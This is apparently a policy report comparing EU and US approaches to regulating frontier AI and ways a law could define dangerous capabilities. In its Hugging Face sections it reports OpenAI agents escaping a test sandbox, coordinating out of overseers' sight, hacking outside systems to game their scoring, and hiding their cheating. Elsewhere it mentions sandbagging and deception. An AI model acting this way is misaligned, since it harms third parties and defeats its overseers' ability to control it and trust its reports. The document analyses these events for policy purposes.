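The high-risk rules, which the Commission had modelled directly on product-safety law, were not ready in time. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but standards bodies and many governments were behind schedule. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

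The Commission had proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). Disagreement over how the Act should fit with existing product laws held up negotiations the following spring, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

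The Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amending law also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery rules. It added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produces child sexual abuse material.

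The delay will have effects after 2027 because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units. Any application sorter that goes on sale before December 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

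The Omnibus made only one change to the chapter on general-purpose models, removing the Commission's power to give the code of practice general legal validity. It explains that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company has complied. A developer that follows the code therefore has less legal protection than a toy maker that follows an official standard.

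### How many models?

The number of models above the threshold in late 2026 is uncertain. By May 2026 at the latest, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, some of them using estimates based on test scores. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the count grows steadily from 33 to that range, it would be very roughly 40 to 90 at the end of 2026.

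The number of these models with safety duties already in force is probably smaller, because some are not for sale in the EU and others are old enough to have until August 2027 to comply. On the other hand, companies don't disclose every model they train.

### Successful adaptation or poor first fit?

The best evidence that the Act adapted successfully is that its rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added late and settled in a few months of 2023, took effect on time for the companies that build the models. The high-risk rules from the original design have been public since 2021 but are behind schedule and still don't apply. They depend on standards bodies and 27 national governments, whereas the rules for models depend mainly on one office and a code that experts wrote in less than a year.

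No other EU law serves the same purpose as the AI Act. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not regulate how developers build or train models, as the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald points out in an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Product-safety law may fit AI models poorly because it starts to apply only when a company puts a product on the market. That timing works for lifts, because an unsold lift endangers hardly anyone outside the factory, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk reports that *The New York Times* found it unclear whether the Act covered the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who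 had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

The exemption is limited to models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market, according to Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes. A developer that plans to sell a large model in the EU also has to notify the AI Office while the model is still in training. Officials learn from this notification that the model exists, but not what it is doing in a test.

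On balance, product-safety law initially fit general-purpose models poorly, and legislators fixed only part of the problem. They added models to the law but kept the assumption that danger begins with a sale. They were also lucky that ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating the text. If OpenAI had released it in 2025, the EU would have had to amend a finished statute. For gene-edited crops, that took eight years after the 2018 ruling.

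The EU can move much faster, as it did with the Omnibus, which went from proposal to law in just over eight months. But most of the Omnibus delayed or lightened duties, and its new bans on sexual images met little opposition. Stricter rules for testing inside AI companies would face much more opposition. They would also need new legislation, because the Commission cannot change the definition of a general-purpose model by delegated act. The first full review of the Act is not due until August 2029.

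## AI law in the United States: disclosure, voluntary commitments and rival bills

The United States has no federal AI safety statute comparable to the EU's. Since 2023 it has tried an executive order, state disclosure laws and voluntary promises. In December 2026, Congress was still considering bills that would override the state laws.

### A reporting duty under a wartime law

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about it, including how the company protected the model from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry and collect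 information from it for national defence.

No publicly known model had reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold at the time, so this was a mild form of anticipatory regulation. The order required companies to report but gave officials no power to stop a model. The Commerce Department could change the threshold without asking Congress. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

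### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold from 2027.

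OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments. It proposed "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a passage quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Under this approach, the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of deciding in advance which precautions they should take. Legislators then dropped plans for a new regulator and limited when the attorney general could sue before harm occurred. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

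Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but on 29 September 2025 he signed a law with the same threshold as SB 1047.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

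| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers, by much the same test |
| What they publish | A safety plan and a report on each new model | Much the same, and they register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
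| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| How definitions change | A state department recommends changes each year from 2027, and the legislature decides | A new state office can write rules, but the main thresholds are in the statute |

Under SB 53, a large developer decides for itself how to handle catastrophic risk, but it has to publish its plan and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Normally every three months, the developer also sends California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries cover some of the period before release, which the EU's product-safety approach mostly leaves out.

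Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. The law therefore required little change from those companies, but made it harder for them to abandon the practices quietly. Anthropic also wanted regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology changed. SB 53 gives them less of that power than SB 1047 would have, because California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions.

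New York legislators passed a stricter version of the state's law in June 2025. It prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected to the 72-hour deadline and to possible multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of it with language from SB 53. The agreed changes removed the prohibition and lowered the fines but kept the 72-hour deadline.

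### Attempts to displace the state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The New York Times* for federal transparency rules instead of the freeze, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze. In December Trump, who could not repeal state AI laws by executive order, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

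Supporters of preemption then started offering federal safety rules in exchange. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page draft that combined preemption with mandatory federal safety evaluations, protections for children and many other provisions, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the bill.

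The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft came soon after Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, and in the same week as an executive order on powerful models. The order set up voluntary federal reviews of companies' new models.

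In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the main AI safety bill before Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. If it passed, states could no longer impose their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

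The new preemption clause appears narrower than the June version, but it has no end date. The three-year limit would have worked as a reopening clause by requiring Congress to decide again whether to displace state law. Without it, preemption would continue even if the federal rules proved weak.

LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If both houses do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

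### The White House Accord

Meanwhile, the Trump administration negotiated directly with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation.

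Officials have since given the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The accord's main advantage is speed. Six large companies agreed to have auditors within about three months, while Congress has not passed an AI safety law in three years of trying. But a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor breaks no law unless it violates some other rule. Smaller or newer companies that did not sign have made no promise.

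### Who would have to prove what

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would require outside checks on developers, displace the same state disclosure laws and use California's damage thresholds for a catastrophe. They differ most in how the government could stop a dangerous model.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model after a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the department would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. To keep the order in place, the department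 would need a written finding and would have to make a new one every 90 days.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prove its case in federal court before a model could be blocked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

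| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Department | A federal court |
| Who has to go to court | The developer, to overturn a final order | The department, to get an order |
| What the court asks | Whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful | Whether the department has proved the danger |
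| Who can update the standards | The department | Congress |

Neither bill would make a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it would require the largest developers to have a licensed verifier assess whether their precautions were adequate. The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a lot of room for judgment.

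Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act would also let verifiers compete, but the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved inadequate. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises this arrangement because it doesn't fix one testing method in law. A weakness of the bill is that it would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to foresee.

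Anthropic had publicly asked for something tougher than its own draft. In June it proposed mandatory testing and fines tied to global revenue, and Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web also ran an article titled *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In 2025 Anthropic had wanted regulators to be able to update rules, but Hashim points out that its draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

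Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and he compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace dangers. He conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

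The fear of abuse is reasonable. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the draft, also calls the government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model "terrible" and "ad hoc". He wants officials to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge.

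The FRONTIER Act does this better than Anthropic's draft, but except on constitutional claims, it would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the department issued a final one. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days, the developer might never get to challenge it. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would fix most of this problem without making the department prove a catastrophe in advance. The bill already protects companies by prohibiting every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds.

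The bill's trigger is a more serious problem. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the Commerce Department could raise that number but not lower it. If a developer found a way to build an equally dangerous model with half as much computation, the department could not use its emergency powers against that model, however clear the danger. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can designate a model below its compute threshold.

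### Lobbying and its results

The companies' election spending far exceeds what AI developers report spending on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million in federal lobbying for 2025, while Meta reported about $26 million on all subjects. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours lighter AI regulation, planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *The New York Times* reported in February that Meta was preparing to spend another $65 million on state races.

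On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. Public First hoped to raise about $50 million in total, or about 40% of Leading the Future's planned budget. The safety side was also relying heavily on a company it wanted the government to regulate.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta, 2024 | Reject SB 1047 | Vetoed |
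| Anthropic, 2024 | Less enforcement before harm in SB 1047 | Mostly granted before the veto |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Pass SB 53 | Granted |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Let compliance with EU or federal arrangements count in California | Possible only for some incident reports |
| Anthropic's Jack Clark, 2025 | Smaller fines and more time to report in New York | Smaller fines, same deadline |
| Supporters of the ten-year freeze, 2025 | Suspend most state AI laws | Refused by the Senate |
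| Anthropic, 2026 | No preemption without a rigorous federal law | No federal preemption so far |

Companies' lobbying was most successful when they asked state governments to weaken a particular duty. The California veto and the New York rewrite both removed prohibitions on releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, because Newsom and Hochul had their own reasons to worry about driving away an important industry. Most of the election money came after both decisions, so it cannot explain them.

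AI companies have had more success stopping bills in Congress than passing them. Three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were close to proposing an AI safety bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to unnamed sources in a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry also object to the audits and data sharing that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June. But supporters of a broad freeze on state AI laws have spent heavily since 2025 without getting one.

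### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main goal seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into a nonpublic Australian government health portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

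SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force that imposed duties on developers, and it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI might have had to report on another ground, that a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether that ground applied. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, so it would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control within 72 hours.

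Stopping the agents would have been harder to justify, because nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Under either federal bill, the Commerce Department would have had to argue that the same models could soon cause a much larger disaster. It might have succeeded, since the agents had already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act would have let the department suspend the agents while it assembled the evidence, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required it to convince a judge first.

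California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state accused the company of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards and called the attack a foreseeable result. Such a lawsuit can punish a company and may make others more careful, but it comes too late to prevent the attack. The FRONTIER Act would still allow such a suit under general state law. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would also preserve state liability law, but Hashim reports that it would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

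Now suppose that in January 2027 a developer finds that an unreleased model can shut down parts of an electricity grid without human help. What happens next depends on which framework applies:

| Framework | What officials would learn | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, if still in force | Results of the developer's safety tests | Nobody, under the order |
| SB 1047, if signed | The safety plan, audits and any incident within 72 hours | A court, if the attorney general showed an imminent threat |
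| SB 53 and RAISE | Periodic risk summaries and reports of serious incidents | Nobody, under these laws |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company or its auditor shares | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed and in operation | A warning within 72 hours of a verifier finding an imminent danger | The Commerce Department, immediately |
| Anthropic's draft, if passed and in operation | A similar warning from an evaluator | A federal court, at the department's request |

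Under the laws that will apply in January, California might not learn about the model for up to three months if nothing has gone wrong yet, and it would then get a summary written by the developer. The FRONTIER Act could not help that soon even if Congress passed it in December, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, and the largest developers could wait up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed before hiring one. The emergency powers have no such delay, but until the verifiers started work, officials would depend mostly on the developer to tell them about an emergency.

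## How a law can define an AI capability that nobody has built

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would depend on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the Commerce Department could never lower. A numerical threshold appeals to legislators because what they fear, such as a model that can shut down an electricity grid, is hard to describe in a statute before anyone has seen it. Training compute is one of at least six triggers that people have proposed for AI regulation.

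| Trigger | Who measures it | When it fires | How a developer could avoid it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Before training ends | Train more efficiently, or copy a larger model | Fast |
| Capability tests | The developer or an outside tester | Once a model has the ability, if the test finds it | Test half-heartedly | Fast |
| Listed traits | Officials, and in the end a court | When a model shows the trait | Split the work among several models | Slowly, if the wording is clear |
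| Perplexity | Anyone who can see the model's predictions | After the first stage of training | Rely more on later training | Badly, if training methods change |
| Expected effects | Forecasters at the company or an agency | Before | Make a convenient forecast | Slowly |
| Harm already done | Investigators and courts | After | Hide the incident | Hardly at all |

### Training compute

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so a rule based on it can apply before a dangerous ability appears. However, officials mostly have to take the developer's word for the total. A 2024 bill published by GovInfo also covered buildings, defining a "covered data center" as machines on one site that can together perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a site would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors can find a building that size more easily than they can detect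 a training run, but it may be used for something other than AI, such as weather forecasting.

The bigger problem is that a compute threshold goes out of date. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP this year, the level at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. If better methods cut the computation needed for that ability threefold a year, a developer will need only about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years, or 1/27 of the original amount. Training that took a month on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips will then take a month on about 370, and the model will fall far below a threshold still set at 10^25 FLOP.

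The assumed rate is close to one that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which gives 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, so the three-year figure could be between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

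Their data end in 2023, and progress has sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast as before. Some of that growth comes from companies spending more on training, so it doesn't directly measure how fast efficiency is improving.

More recently, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper, so the estimate probably overstates how fast the compute needed for training falls. If training compute did fall that fast, the ability in the example would take 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, which about five H100s could perform in a month. Assuming a threefold fall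 each year is therefore fairly cautious, and even at that rate the threshold fails within a few years.

Legislators also have to decide whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. They should raise it as companies train larger models if the law is aimed at the most advanced ones, but lower it every year if the law is aimed at a particular danger, because a model that helps people build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when more people can afford to train it. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would reach the bill's threshold in a year and then drop below it.

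Compute is also easy to undercount. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and report only the small model's training. Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, proposes counting every computation that could have changed a given output. That total would presumably include the large model's training. It would also include the computation a model uses while answering a question, which ordinary training thresholds leave out. But counting this way would require records from every company whose model contributed, and some of those companies may be abroad.

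### Capability tests

Officials could require tests of what the model can do instead of counting operations. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group that leading developers set up, describes one careful method. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps in, say, a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

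Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 7 of 20 with it. Even if the model were useless, a gap at least that big would occur by chance about one time in eight. A legislator who wants a firm answer has to pay for a larger trial and wait for the results. The legislator must also decide how large an increase in the success rate is too much.

Under their current safety policies, companies choose in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, and when and how to test for them. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would instead have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers who released an advanced system without complying would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. Official testers have less reason to be lenient, though they would still need the developer's help to bring out a model's full abilities.

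This trigger is politically appealing because people who disagree about the future can agree to it. If a model never gains the ability, the extra duties never begin. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, makes this point about "if-then commitments", which are promises to act if a test shows that a model has a specified ability. But it also warns that capability tests are not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expect.

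Tests are most useful for ruling out a dangerous capability when models fail them. If a model can't answer routine laboratory questions, it probably can't guide a beginner through making a virus. Once it answers them all, the test no longer rules anything out, and the developer needs a harder one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies have almost no harder tests left. It suggests using unsolved research problems, which would be hard enough, but a model's failure to solve a famous problem in mathematics is weak evidence about whether it can break into a hospital's computers.

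ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly AI systems can go from failing a test to nearly solving it. The test puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

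If a legislator had picked 50% in March as a mark for some distant future model, a model would have reached it about eight months later. At the median pace of federal rulemaking, an agency that proposed the threshold on the day the test came out would probably still be reviewing public comments. The two November scores raise another problem, because the same model would fall above or below a 90% threshold depending on the software around it. The law therefore has to specify the setup, and the sensible choice is the best one testers can find, because a criminal would look for it too.

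Models may also hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are developers prepared to control super-intelligent AI? (2025)* describes a Penn State project to reduce it. A developer can get much the same result by not trying very hard to find out what its model can do. METR has also reported that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for a legal test.

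### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas tried to describe the dangerous abilities in words. Their bill, introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on models that take 10^25 or more operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

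The sponsors' definition seems to have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they later introduced covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

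Present models are hard to place under either version. Astra's 70.3% score on ARC-AGI-3 is below what people can do and its 100% score equals it, so its classification could depend on the September summary's wording about easy modification. Classification also depends on which people a model is compared with, since a model that beats the average adult at most written tasks may still lose to the best specialist in each. "Most tasks" requires a list of tasks, and whoever writes the list largely decides the answer. Nobody can directly test whether a model could disempower humanity, since a successful test would itself cause the disaster.

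The sponsors evidently saw that a ban on the finished thing would come too late, so they added "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. Five of the six can be checked against models that exist:

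| Precursor trait | Do present systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes, according to the sponsors |
| Getting round restrictions to hack computers | Yes, as the Hugging Face break-in showed |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends how much help counts |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, on some occasions |
| Modifying its own functions | Arguably, if an agent can rewrite its own instructions or tools |

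The deception entry is based partly on the same break-in. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The bill's wording on research is "automate or greatly accelerate", and its sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

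*Reason*, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, is right in its main complaint. By the sponsors' own account, the ban would cover models that the leading companies already sell. Both reckless and deliberate violations would carry criminal penalties, with up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The ban includes possession, so a university that had downloaded a capable model could be breaking the law. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But a model good enough to speed up medical research can probably speed up AI research too.

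Two of the bill's provisions also conflict. The pause on large models is temporary, and companies could apply for a charter afterwards, but the ban on precursors has no end date. If nearly every large model shows one of the six traits, the new department may have almost nothing to charter.

Listing warning signs is still a good idea, because a trait, unlike a compute threshold, doesn't become obsolete when training gets cheaper. But the trait needs to be something people can check, like a fusion machine's need for active cooling. Deception is harder to check, because a model can deceive people in every conversation or in one in a million. Developers could also have one model propose experiments and another run them, then argue that neither automates research. Scotts avoided the plant-pest trigger in a similar way, by engineering its bluegrass without genetic material from plant pests. The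 list would work much better as a reason for an official review than as the definition of a crime.

### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested a measure called perplexity, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026).

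Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose it gives the next four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as somebody choosing among four equally likely words. For a text of N words, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

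where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Lower is better. Models really predict tokens, which are often pieces of words, and different models cut text up differently. A fair comparison has to convert the results to a common unit such as bits per character.

The measure takes little compute, and it improves smoothly as models grow, so a developer can forecast it before a training run. It requires only text that the model has never seen, so nobody has to write exam questions. An official with private, unpublished writing could check a company's figure in an afternoon.

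Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, gives an odd picture of human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. Those models could not do most people's jobs, so a law could not base its perplexity limits on the human score. Someone would have to work out which level of perplexity goes with which danger.

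Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. The second stage can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction, which may even get worse. A company that had used up its allowance in the first stage would naturally put more effort into the second. That would be a strange thing for a safety rule to encourage, because rewarding a model for results can also teach it to get them by cheating.

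Companies could reasonably agree on separate limits for the later training, but those limits would need some other measure, probably capability tests, and would bring back the problems of those tests. Perplexity is too narrow to be the only limit, though it could be a useful early warning about the first stage of training.

### Expected effects, and Anthropic's own threshold

A law can also define a capability by what a model is likely to cause. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan partly takes this approach. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists "catastrophic risk" among the defined terms, so officials could consider harm that has not happened. Such wording stays applicable as technology changes because it doesn't mention any particular technology. But somebody has to make a forecast, and the people with the best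 information usually work for the developer.

Anthropic has tried a trigger like this on itself. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the threshold is met if the company observes or expects that speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

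A definition that counts expectations is better. If AI is speeding up the work, a company that waits for proof may have much more capable models by the time the proof arrives. Anthropic was already reporting "early signs" of the effect in May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic also has a reason to be careful in this type of document, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. But investors may like to hear that progress is about to accelerate, so the announcement isn't simply an admission against the company's interest.

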